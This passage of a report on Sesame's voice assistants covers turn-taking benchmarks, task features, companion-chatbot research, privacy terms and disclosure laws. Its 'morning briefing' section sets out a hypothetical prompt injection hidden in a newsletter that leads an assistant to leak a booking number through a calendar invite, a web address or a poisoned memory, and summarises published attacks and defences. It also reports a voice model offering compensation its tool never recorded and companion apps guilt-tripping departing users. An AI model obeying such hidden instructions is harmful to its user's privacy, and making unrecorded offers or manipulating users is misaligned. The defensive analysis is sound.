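People give way more slowly than they reply. After an interruption began, the interrupted actor went on speaking for a median of 1.48 seconds. An agent that stopped talking after VAP's 994 ms, which Eskimez and colleagues consider slow, would still yield sooner than these actors typically did. The comparison slightly favors VAP, because people may notice an interruption at once and still choose to finish their sentence.

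### Newer entries

Eskimez and colleagues also keep a public leaderboard for ends of turn. By late November 2026, it had 15 entries from outside developers, and 13 had higher recall than VAP.

| System | Ends of turn found | Pauses misjudged | Median delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kuroko | 98.3% | 6.5% | 619 ms |
| OpenYap Turn | 97.8% | 7.7% | 298 ms |
| Neosapience Nunchi v2 | 95.9% | 6.4% | 254 ms |
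| Tavus Sparrow-2 | 93.0% | 8.4% | 615 ms |
| Voice Activity Projection | 84.5% | 5.5% | 368 ms |

In August, Eskimez and colleagues concluded that no system combined speed, selectivity and high recall, but that is no longer true for ends of turn. OpenYap Turn and Nunchi v2 both detect far more endings than VAP, and sooner, with slightly more false alarms. On the whole corpus, Nunchi's rates would mean about 340 missed endings and 270 false alarms, compared with about 1,270 and 230 for VAP. None of the new entries anticipates endings as people do, since even the fastest typically detects an ending a quarter of a second after the speaker has stopped.

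Systems like Sparrow-2 work very differently from the older silence timers. Johnson and Du Bois write that Sparrow-2 updates its estimate of what is happening in the conversation 100 times a second, and that Tavus trained it on 16,000 real and 2,000 synthetic conversations. It found 92.4% of endings in the public conversations, which developers can use to check their own scores, and 93.0% in the test. It therefore does not seem to have been tuned too closely to the public conversations.

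Johnson and Du Bois also report that Sparrow-2 found 97.4% of the interruptions in the public conversations. High recall alone proves little on that track, because the loudness detector found 99.6% in the test.

The leaderboard relies partly on trust. Sesame publishes the test audio but keeps the labels secret. Developers run their own systems and email the results. They must affirm that each decision used only the audio up to that moment, but the scorer cannot verify this from the submitted times. Sesame does require a public description of each system.

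Sesame has not entered any of its own systems. It developed its models with this method but has published no TurnBench scores for them, so the benchmark does not measure how well Maya, Miles, Simone or Charlie time their replies in the app. If the app uses a full-duplex model, TurnBench could currently score it only on ends of turns, as with Gemini and Moshi.

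## From conversation to tasks, paid plans and glasses, June to December 2026

While Sesame was measuring conversational timing, it was also expanding what the app's characters could do. By June 2026 they could read a user's email and change the user's calendar. By October the app had an Android version, paid plans and scheduled tasks, and Sesame was preparing the public for its glasses.

### The app in October 2026

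In its guide of 5 October, Sesame describes an app for both iPhone and Android. The only characters are still Maya, Miles, Simone and Charlie, which Sesame now calls voice assistants. Besides calling and texting them, users can exchange voice notes with them and receive files. Users can also set up a shortcut that starts a call with one press of the iPhone's Action button or one tap in Android's Quick Settings.

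The guide lists 98 countries and territories, compared with 39 countries at the May launch. The real growth may be smaller, because 29 of the 98 are places such as Guam, Réunion and the Isle of Man, which Jiang may not have counted in May. India, Brazil and China are not on the list.

Sesame officially supports only English. Its assistants can also speak and understand some other languages, including French, German, Italian, Spanish, Chinese, Japanese and Korean, but Sesame warns that this support is early and may be less reliable. Timing could be one weak point, because the usual gap between turns varies by language. TurnBench is all in English, so a good score on it would not show that an assistant replies at the right moment in Japanese.

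The app now has a free plan and paid ones. Every plan covers conversation and tasks, and Sesame invites people to "start with a little and upgrade when you need more", which suggests that paying customers mainly get more use of the same features. The guide contains no prices or usage limits and refers readers to a separate plan page. Apple and Google manage the subscriptions and any refunds. After a user cancels, the plan runs to the end of the period they paid for, and the account then moves to the free plan.

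The early App Store reviewer who suspected Sesame's app of collecting data added that a paid subscription would turn it into "an unethical data farm". Another reviewer wanted more security features. Both wrote before the assistants could do much with users' accounts.

### What the assistants can do for a user

In May the assistants could search the web, take notes and set reminders. In June, Sesame (2026) published instructions for connecting Gmail and Google Calendar, which give an assistant much wider powers:

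- In Gmail, it can search and read messages, label them, look up contacts, and draft and send email with the user's approval.
- In Calendar, it can view events, including those on calendars that other people share with the user. It can also create, change and delete events, set up recurring meetings and find times when everyone is free.

In its instructions, Sesame mentions approval only for email, so it is unclear whether the app also asks before deleting a meeting or inviting someone to one.

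By October, users could also connect Google Drive, and Sesame writes in its guide that the assistants "have their own computer" for browsing the web. Sesame doesn't explain what kind of computer this is, but it is presumably on a server, so the work can continue without the user's phone. A user might ask for a place to stay on a trip, put the phone away, and get a message when the results are ready. Response time matters much less here than in conversation, because users don't expect hotel results within 200 ms.

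Users can save a task they want to repeat as a "skill", a set of instructions in plain language. They tell an assistant what should happen and when, and can change the skill later in the same way. Sesame's examples include checking the weather before a hike, preparing for tomorrow's meetings and gathering news stories for a train journey. A skill can run on request or on a schedule. The app's Activity tab shows recent tasks, schedules and skills.

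For services that Sesame has not built in, the assistants can use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024 for connecting AI systems to outside tools and data. Suppose a public library offers an MCP server. The server gives the assistant a list of tools, such as one for renewing loans, with a short description of each tool and the details it requires. When the user asks to keep a book longer, the assistant's language model picks the renewal tool and fills in the title. The server renews the loan and returns the new due date, which the assistant can say aloud. Because every server describes its tools in the same format, Sesame doesn't have to write separate software for each library.

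Sesame supports MCP servers that use OAuth, a standard way to give an app access to an account without giving it the password. OAuth confirms that the user agreed to the connection but can't confirm that the server's developer is honest. Sesame tells users to make sure they trust the developer before connecting.

Each assistant has its own permissions and memory. A user can let Maya read email without letting Charlie do so. Some apps come preinstalled, but the user still has to log in to them and can withdraw access with one tap.

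### A morning briefing with a hidden instruction

Sesame's suggestions for skills include a morning briefing. Suppose Leah asks Maya to summarise her new email and the day's meetings at seven every weekday. Sesame has not published how its software handles this, but a typical system would work roughly as follows.

1. At seven, the schedule starts the skill. Leah is still asleep.
2. The software fetches two calendar events and three emails: a note from a colleague, a bank notice and a hotel newsletter.
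3. It combines Leah's instructions, the events and the emails into one long text and passes this to a language model.
4. The model writes the briefing, and Maya sends it to Leah as a voice note.

The third step is the weak point. The newsletter's sender could use white letters on a white background to tell any assistant that reads the mailbox to find the user's latest hotel booking, put the confirmation number in a calendar event and invite an address that belongs to the sender. Leah would not see this line if she opened the newsletter, but the model would receive it as ordinary text, in the same sequence as her instructions.

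Developers call this attack prompt injection. The attacker puts instructions into material that an AI system will read, and the system may follow them as though they came from its user. Ordinary software usually keeps commands and data apart, so the text of an email cannot change what a mail program does. A language model receives both commands and data as text. Training can make it much more likely to follow the user and ignore instructions in the newsletter, but does not guarantee this, and an attacker can keep trying different wordings until one works.

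Whether approval protects Leah depends on what the hidden line asks for.

| What the hidden line makes Maya do | Consequence | Does approval of outgoing email help? |
|---|---|---|
| Email the booking number to the attacker | The draft waits for Leah | Yes, if she checks the recipient and the text |
| Invite the attacker to an event that contains the number | The attacker can read the event | Only if the app also asks before it sends invitations |
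| Open a web address that contains the number | The attacker's site records the address | No |
| Report that the ten o'clock meeting is off | Leah misses the meeting | No, because Maya sends nothing |
| Save a false fact about Leah | The error may return in later calls | No |

The last case is possible because Sesame may turn conversation data, including context from connected apps, into memories. Incognito Mode prevents this, but Sesame describes it as a setting for conversations and does not say whether it applies to a skill that runs on its own.

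An attacker can steal information this way only if the assistant can see private information, reads text from strangers, and can send information out. An assistant with access to Gmail meets the first two conditions, since anyone who knows the address can write to it. Web browsing meets the third.

*Invitation Is All You Need* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025) describes a very similar attack on Google's Gemini assistant. The researchers hid instructions in calendar invitations. When the recipients later asked Gemini about their schedule, it read the instructions, and the researchers could make it delete events or operate devices in the home. Google added protections after they reported the problem. The study showed that the attack was practical against an assistant in everyday use, but did not measure how often criminals try it.

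### Which defences help

Training the model to recognise hidden instructions, or putting a filter in front of it, may not stop a determined attacker. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 such defences, some against prompt injection and others against attempts to make a model break its own rules. They report success rates above 90% against most of the defences, while the developers of most had reported rates near zero. The results differ because the developers had mostly tried a fixed set of known attacks, whereas Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence, as a determined attacker would. Filters may still stop careless attacks, which could well be the majority.

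A second approach assumes that the model may be fooled and limits the consequences. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) splits the work between two models. The first receives only the user's request and writes a plan. The second reads the untrusted emails but has no tools. Ordinary software carries out the plan, tracks where each piece of information came from, and blocks any step that would send it somewhere it should not go. The system completed 77% of a set of simulated office tasks, compared with 84% for a system without the protection.

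For Leah's briefing, the plan would be to fetch the email, fetch the calendar and write a summary. The newsletter cannot add an invitation, because the first model finished the plan before anything read the newsletter, but it could still put a false statement in the summary. The separation is harder to maintain if Leah asks Maya to deal with whatever has come in overnight, because the plan then has to depend on what the emails contain.

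Asking the user first is the protection that Sesame describes most clearly. It works well for email, because anyone who reads the draft should notice an unknown address. The check is weaker by voice, because a person who is driving or running may hear "Shall I send the reply?" and say yes without hearing the recipient's full address. People are also likely to listen less carefully after approving many harmless drafts in a row.

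Separate permissions help if people plan around them. Leah could give Maya access to her email and use Miles for web research, so that a malicious page Miles reads could not reach her inbox. This would not protect her from a malicious email that Maya reads, and Sesame does not mention a way to turn off Maya's browsing.

Sesame also writes that it retrieves only the minimum data it needs from Google and encrypts it. Retrieving less data leaves less for an attacker to steal. Encryption protects the data from people who intercept or copy it, but not from prompt injection, which works through an assistant that already has legitimate access. Neither Sesame's guide nor its page on Google apps mentions prompt injection. The company may well have defences that it doesn't describe there, but users deciding whether to connect an inbox have no published test results to consult.

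### The larger companies' voice products

Sesame's assistants now compete with products from OpenAI, Google and Meta, which combine speech with tasks in different ways.

OpenAI has been the most explicit about listening while speaking. In the freight negotiations, GPT‑Live, its full-duplex model of July 2026, never mistook a caller's "ok" for agreement to a deal, but it often offered compensation that its tool had not recorded. For an assistant with access to someone's calendar, unrecorded offers matter more than annoying pauses because they can cost money.

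In TurnBench, Google's Gemini Live rarely spoke during pauses but often failed to answer. On Lin and colleagues' spoken tasks, it answered fastest but passed slightly fewer tasks than OpenAI's GPT-Realtime. GPT-Realtime is a different model from GPT‑Live, so these results don't show which company's current voice product is better.

Shanklin (2026), in *Meta's Muse AI agent is coming to its AI glasses*, reported in September that Meta would bring its Muse agent to its glasses, and gave the example of booking a flight while jogging. That goes further than the examples in Sesame's guide, where an assistant looks for a place to stay but leaves the booking to the user. Muse was not among TurnBench's 14 systems or the agents that Lin and colleagues tested, so neither provides scores to compare with Gemini's.

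Sesame's app has no scores from those tests either. Its assistants may be better company than their rivals, as many reviewers thought, but the published results don't show whether they listen better or do tasks more reliably. Google also has the advantage of running the email and calendar services that Sesame's assistants need permission to use.

### Glasses

Sesame has planned glasses since the web demo began. In *Bringing the computer to life*, on an earlier version of its home page, Sesame promised light eyewear for all-day use, with good audio and a companion that could "observe the world alongside you". That wording suggests a camera but does not promise one, since the companion could also observe through microphones.

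In May 2026, the App Store page gave 2027 as the release date for the glasses. In October, Sesame published two posts about them on successive days, *Made in Japan* and *A new form of eyewear*, and presented them as all-day glasses that belong beside the world's best frames. The guide from the same week repeats the 2027 date and calls Japan "the home of optical craft". The emphasis on frame quality makes sense for glasses meant to be worn all day, but battery life matters too, and the guide gives no figure for it. The guide also omits the price, the weight, the month of release and whether the glasses have a camera or a display.

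Meanwhile, competitors have announced products with prices. Meta introduced its own line of smart glasses on 23 June 2026, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Meta is now designing its own, cheaper AI smart glasses*. Meta designed them in-house, although its announcement also credits the eyewear group EssilorLuxottica. The glasses start at $299 and come in 26 styles, with open-ear speakers, adjustable nose pads and a button that calls up Meta's assistant. Buyers can have an optician add prescription lenses later without losing the warranty.

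Google and Samsung took longer. They announced their glasses at Google's 2026 developer conference, and Samsung (2026) showed the designs in London on 22 July. Dezeen's *Google and Samsung launch AI-powered Intelligent Eyewear* describes two versions, an "audio-only" one for the autumn and a later one with a small display in the lens. The "audio-only" version has no display, but it can take photos, and Izadi (2026), in *See our intelligent eyewear lineup and pre-order your pair*, lists a 12-megapixel camera. Pre-orders opened on 12 November. Mehta (2026), in *You can finally pre-order Samsung’s smart glasses with Android XR*, gives a starting price of $395 and a release date of 10 December, close to the end of the promised season. The glasses work with the iPhone and with some Samsung and Google phones.

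| | Sesame | Google and Samsung | Meta Glasses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting price | Not in Sesame's guide | $395 | $299 |
| Date | 2027 | Pre-orders from 12 November 2026, release on 10 December | Announced 23 June 2026 |
| Frames | Made in Japan | Designs by Gentle Monster and Warby Parker | 26 styles |
| Assistant | Sesame's voice assistants | Gemini | Meta AI, with Muse to follow |

On 30 October, Mangalam (2026) reported in *Senators send stern letter to Meta over privacy risks* that US senators Ron Wyden and Edward Markey had called Meta's camera glasses "tailor-made for invading the privacy of its users and bystanders". The senators gave Meta a deadline of 25 November. Sesame would avoid much of this problem by leaving out a camera, although microphones that people wear all day would still pick up bystanders' conversations. It would also give up most of what "observe the world" seemed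 to offer, because an assistant without a camera could not read a menu or identify a building.

Glasses would also make conversational timing harder than it is on a phone. Someone who starts a call in an app clearly wants to talk to the assistant, but someone who wears the glasses all day also talks to colleagues, shop staff and children, so the assistant has to detect which remarks are meant for it. TurnBench does not test this, because the two people in each recording talk only to each other.

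If the glasses have no display, users also lose the search cards and written drafts that let them check an assistant's work. Leah could still read an email on her phone before approving it, but the glasses are meant to make that unnecessary.

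## Attachment, privacy and the rules for human-sounding AI

No published study appears to have measured how talking with Maya, Miles, Simone or Charlie affects people, or to have used CSM to study this. The evidence on attachment, loneliness and trust comes from other products, mainly ChatGPT, Replika and Character.AI. Some of it is closely relevant to Sesame's app, whose characters have expressive voices, long memories and, if the user allows it, access to email.

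### Four weeks of talking to ChatGPT

The closest study is a randomised trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). The researchers asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice with a professional manner, or an engaging voice that was more expressive and responsive. They also assigned people to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations.

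Everyone had the same daily task, but people with the engaging voice used ChatGPT for an average of 6.16 minutes a day, compared with 5.56 for the neutral voice and 4.35 for text. Among people who used it for the same length of time, those in the voice groups finished the month slightly less lonely and less dependent on the chatbot than those who typed. The differences in loneliness were 0.03 and 0.04 on a scale from 1 to 4, probably too small to notice. These advantages shrank with heavier use. People who talked to the neutral voice the longest socialised less and had more trouble controlling their use than people who typed for as long.

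Comparing people with equal usage may also make the voices look better than they are. Six minutes a day was about average with the engaging voice but well above average with text, so someone who typed for six minutes was probably keener on the chatbot than someone who talked for six. Keen users may be more likely to become dependent whichever version they use. *An Experimental Apparatus for Embodied Conversational AI* (November 2026) supports a cautious reading. It cites a four-week trial with text and two voice modes, almost certainly this one, as finding no significant effect of the mode on loneliness or socialising.

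The clearest pattern in the trial was that people who used ChatGPT more each day ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, whichever version they had. But they chose how long to use it, so loneliness may have led them to use it more.

Fang and colleagues found that text drew out more emotion than voice, which challenges earlier assumptions that people engage more emotionally with more human-like AI. People who typed shared more about themselves, perhaps because typing in public is more private than speaking. An automated classifier also flagged the engaging voice for ignoring the user's boundaries in 14% of its messages, compared with 3% for text. The researchers suggest this may be because the voice cut people off before they had worked out what to say. If so, bad timing can make an agent seem uncaring as well as clumsy.

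The trial had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether using one is better than using none. The instructions for the engaging voice changed its words as well as its sound, so the trial can't isolate the effect of the sound alone. Four of the researchers worked at OpenAI.

### Attachment after the novelty wears off

*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) appears to draw on the same 981 people. It reports that a month of daily conversations shifted people's preferences towards AI and away from humans, but only when the conversations turned personal.

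In two further experiments, researchers asked people whether they wanted to share an emotional experience with a human or an AI, then randomly assigned them to one. Only those who had chosen AI rated its support as better. But five minutes of texting with an AI made people more willing to choose one next time, even if they had originally wanted a human. Someone who opens Sesame's app to check their schedule and ends up talking about a meeting they dread could similarly become more willing to confide in an AI.

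*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a British trial of AI friendliness in which 2,028 adults talked with a language model every weekday for four weeks. The researchers made the model warmer or colder in small steps by adjusting its internal activity. The warm versions joked, claimed to have feelings and showed interest in the user.

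In the first session, people found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had fallen to 4 points. Sadness at the end of conversations rose over the month, and faster with the warm versions, though most of the increase came in the last week, when people were about to lose access. About 23% of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less. This pattern was more common with the warm versions, by about one person in every 23. Warmth had no detectable effect on emotional or social health.

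These results bear on Iribe and Kumar's argument that an expressive voice would stay appealing after its novelty wore off. In the British trial, much of the appeal of friendliness faded within a month, but people's attachment did not. Moderately warm versions of the model produced the most attachment, and the warmest put people off. However, Kirk and colleagues varied the model's manner, not the sound of a voice, so a voice like Maya's might stay appealing for longer.

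The evidence over longer periods is weaker. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for talking with invented characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. The most engaged users spent less time with other people in person, and people who spent less time with others had lower wellbeing, but both links were weak. The second survey measured chatbot use, social contact and wellbeing at the same time, so it cannot show whether using the chatbot reduced social contact or people turned to the chatbot because they already had less of it.

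*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) describes a three-week trial of Replika that included a control group without AI. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises a 21-day trial with 183 people, apparently the same one, in which word games were more habit-forming than the AI companion.

The same paper describes an audit of six companion apps. Five used emotional pressure, such as guilt, when people tried to say goodbye, and this increased engagement. A company can design its app without such pressure, however human its voices sound. Nobody appears to have published a similar audit of how Sesame's characters end a call.

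### Can people tell?

People often can't tell a good copy of a human voice from the original. Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, played single sentences to 50 British listeners. The listeners judged 72% of the real recordings to be human, compared with 70% of the cloned voices and 39% of the AI voices that weren't copied from a particular person. All the AI voices came from the company ElevenLabs. The researchers removed breaths and hesitations from both the human and AI recordings, which may have made real people harder to recognise.

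Conversation gives listeners more evidence about whether a voice is human. In *Human or Machine?*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) recorded people talking with nine speech systems, none of them from Sesame, and asked 397 others to judge whether the second speaker was human. These listeners judged the systems to be human between 7% and 31% of the time, depending on the system, compared with 87% for the second speaker in real English conversations.

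The systems' delivery was a bigger problem than their words. Their rhythm was too regular, they stressed the wrong words, and they rarely said "um" or took an audible breath. Maya might have done better, since reviewers of the 2025 demo noticed its chuckles and hesitations, but that would need testing. Li and colleagues evened out the gaps between turns and left out many human conversations with interruptions, so people could not identify the machines by their slow replies, as they might in real use.

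Listeners in both studies knew they were looking for machines. *The role of prompt, voice, and personality factors* covers AI voices in mindfulness exercises, where people have less reason to be suspicious. It reports that listeners were more likely to mistake a trained AI voice for a human one when it had no AI label.

### Trust, disclosure and the word "companion"

A voice does not have to sound human to seem trustworthy. Before telling listeners that some of the voices were artificial, Lavan and colleagues asked them to rate how trustworthy each one sounded on a 100-point scale. The invented voices, which listeners found the least human, scored 57.9, compared with 53.8 for the real voices in the same comparison. Clones also scored slightly higher than real voices, but that difference could have been chance. These ratings are first impressions of a sentence about rainbows and don't measure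 whether listeners would trust a voice's advice.

The evidence that a lifelike voice makes people reveal more is mixed. In the ChatGPT trial, people told the engaging voice more overall than the neutral one, but expressed feelings to both about equally. They revealed more when typing than when talking to either voice. Kirk and colleagues found that people felt slightly more comfortable sharing personal information with a warmer model, though comfort was high across all versions, at 68 out of 100.

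How a company describes its product may also affect trust. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) reports that people who watched a short video presenting language models as tools trusted the models' answers more than people who watched one presenting them as companions, with average ratings of 4.77 and 4.31.

Sesame has changed what it calls its characters. In February 2025 Iribe and Kumar wrote of "companions". Sesame called the characters "personal agents" in the App Store description of the preview released in May 2026, and by October its guide used "voice assistants", although the app still had an "Agent Hub". If the result from the videos also applies to these labels, people may rely more on an assistant's answers than on a companion's. But a video is a much stronger cue than one word, and the characters still have a friendly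 manner.

### What users gain

Companionship is the benefit users mention most readily. One reviewer on Sesame's App Store page, who had talked with Maya for over a year, wrote that the product had "stamped a place in my life" alongside a partner and another AI system used for work. A single enthusiastic review can't show how common this is, but it shows that someone can talk with Maya regularly while in a human relationship.

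Many people also value a listener who won't judge them. In Shi and colleagues' surveys, people expected AI to be less judgmental than a human, but also less emotionally supportive. On its App Store page, Sesame suggests talking things through before a hard conversation. Someone who plans to ask for a pay rise will have to do it aloud, so it makes sense to practise aloud, and a partner that can interrupt is closer to the real meeting than a text box. None of the trials above tested whether such practice helps.

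Voice can also make AI easier to use for people who cannot easily type or read a screen. Some of them may speak slowly or pause longer than most people, and an agent that treats every long pause as the end of a turn would keep interrupting them. As of June 2026, Sesame had not listed any accessibility features for the app on the App Store.

### Sesame's rules and its contracts

Shi and colleagues found that people expected an AI to keep a conversation more confidential than a human partner would. The confidentiality of conversations in Sesame's app depends on documents few users read. The user guide gives a friendly summary, but the binding conditions are in Sesame's *Terms of Use* (2026), last edited on 6 October, and its *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026), from July. Sesame's *Privacy Policy* has no date, and the version compared here was online in June 2026.

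| Subject | User guide | Other documents |
|---|---|---|
| Age | At least 18 | The terms and the App Store rating also require 18, but the privacy policy speaks only of children under 13 |
| Romance and sex | Not designed for romantic roleplay | The use policy bans sexually explicit content but does not mention romance |
| Improving Sesame's models | Uses conversations only with permission | The terms allow training on logged-in users' content, with an opt-out |
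| Staff review | Calls only in rare cases, such as a critical bug or a ban appeal | The terms allow review of content at any time and for any reason |
| Selling data | Never | The privacy policy lets a new owner of the company receive it |

A user who breaks the rules first gets a warning from the assistant, which tries to steer the conversation elsewhere. Several violations can lead to a suspension, during which the user can't call or text, and repeated ones lead to a ban. Users can appeal by email. Abusing the assistants also counts as a violation. The rules on romance are unclear. Neither the guide nor the use policy explains what Maya should do when a user tells her "I love you" but hasn't requested anything explicit.

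Sesame does not state in its terms whether training is on by default, so "permission" could mean that users must switch it on or merely that they have not switched it off. Opting out covers only data collected afterwards, and the company may continue to train models on earlier conversations. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025) found that six large AI companies all trained on users' chats by default and that most offered an opt-out.

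Connected apps are a partial exception. Sesame does not train its language models on data taken directly from a user's inbox, but it may train on conversations about that data if the user has allowed training. If Leah has allowed it and Maya reads her a summary of an email from her doctor, Sesame may train on the spoken summary but not on the email. People who use only the website, without an account, have stronger protection because Sesame normally deletes their conversations after 30 days and does not train on them without consent.

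Apple's label for the app lists six kinds of data that Sesame may link to a user's identity: location, contact details, user content, identifiers, usage data and diagnostics. The label doesn't mention voice, which presumably falls under user content. In its privacy policy, Sesame classifies voice as biometric information, which is more sensitive because people cannot change their voice as they can a password. Sesame also asks users not to give personal information while using the service, except for support, even though the app remembers its users and offers to read their email.

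Sesame forbids using the service or its output "for comparative analysis", so anyone who wanted to repeat the MIT and OpenAI trial with Maya as an extra condition would probably need the company's agreement.

### The laws on companion chatbots and disclosure

Three laws set rules for telling people that they are talking to a machine. Two apply only to companion systems, which they define by what a system does, so calling Maya an assistant does not determine whether they cover her.

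California's SB 243, which took effect on 1 January 2026, defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives "adaptive, human-like responses", can meet "a user's social needs" and can sustain a relationship over several interactions. Sesame's app seems to fit this definition because its characters have names and personalities, and Sesame says on the App Store that their memory grows "the way you'd actually get to know someone". The law exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service or productivity, but the app is also for conversation.

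SB 243 also exempts some stand-alone voice devices, but not those that sustain a relationship across interactions. Sesame's planned glasses would probably not qualify if they had Maya's memory.

New York's law, in force since 5 November 2025, is narrower. A system counts as an AI companion only if it simulates a lasting human-like relationship by doing all three of the following: remembering earlier sessions, keeping up a dialogue about personal matters, and asking "unprompted or unsolicited emotion-based questions". Sesame's app remembers earlier sessions and invites personal conversation, but whether it asks such questions is debatable. The 2025 demo came close when it asked a reviewer "Why are you giggling?", but it was reacting to a laugh. New York also exempts systems designed and marketed mainly for efficiency, research or technical help. Sesame's scheduled tasks and email tools strengthen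 the case for that exemption, while its emphasis on personality weakens it.

The EU's AI Act has no special definition of a companion, but its Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026 to AI systems that interact directly with people. Sesame says in its terms that its services are intended for users in the United States, but its guide lists all 27 EU countries as supported, so it would be hard to argue that the rule does not apply.

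| Law | When people must learn that they are talking to AI |
|---|---|
| California | If a reasonable person would otherwise be misled into thinking it was human |
| New York | At the start of an interaction, though once a day is enough, and every three hours if it continues |
| EU | Unless it is obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person |

Someone who downloads an AI app and taps on Maya's name already knows that Maya is an AI, which may satisfy the Californian and European tests. A friend who joins the call on speakerphone may not know, and Lavan and colleagues' results suggest that people can't always tell from the voice alone. New York requires its notice even when everyone on the call knows Maya is an AI. Its three-hour reminder would rarely matter if calls are as short as they were in the web demo.

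Both state laws also require companies to have a procedure for responding to users who talk about suicide or self-harm, including referral to crisis services, and California requires companies to publish theirs. In its use policy, Sesame tells people in a mental health emergency to contact emergency services or a crisis hotline, but neither the policy nor the guide explains what Maya does when someone mentions suicide during a call.
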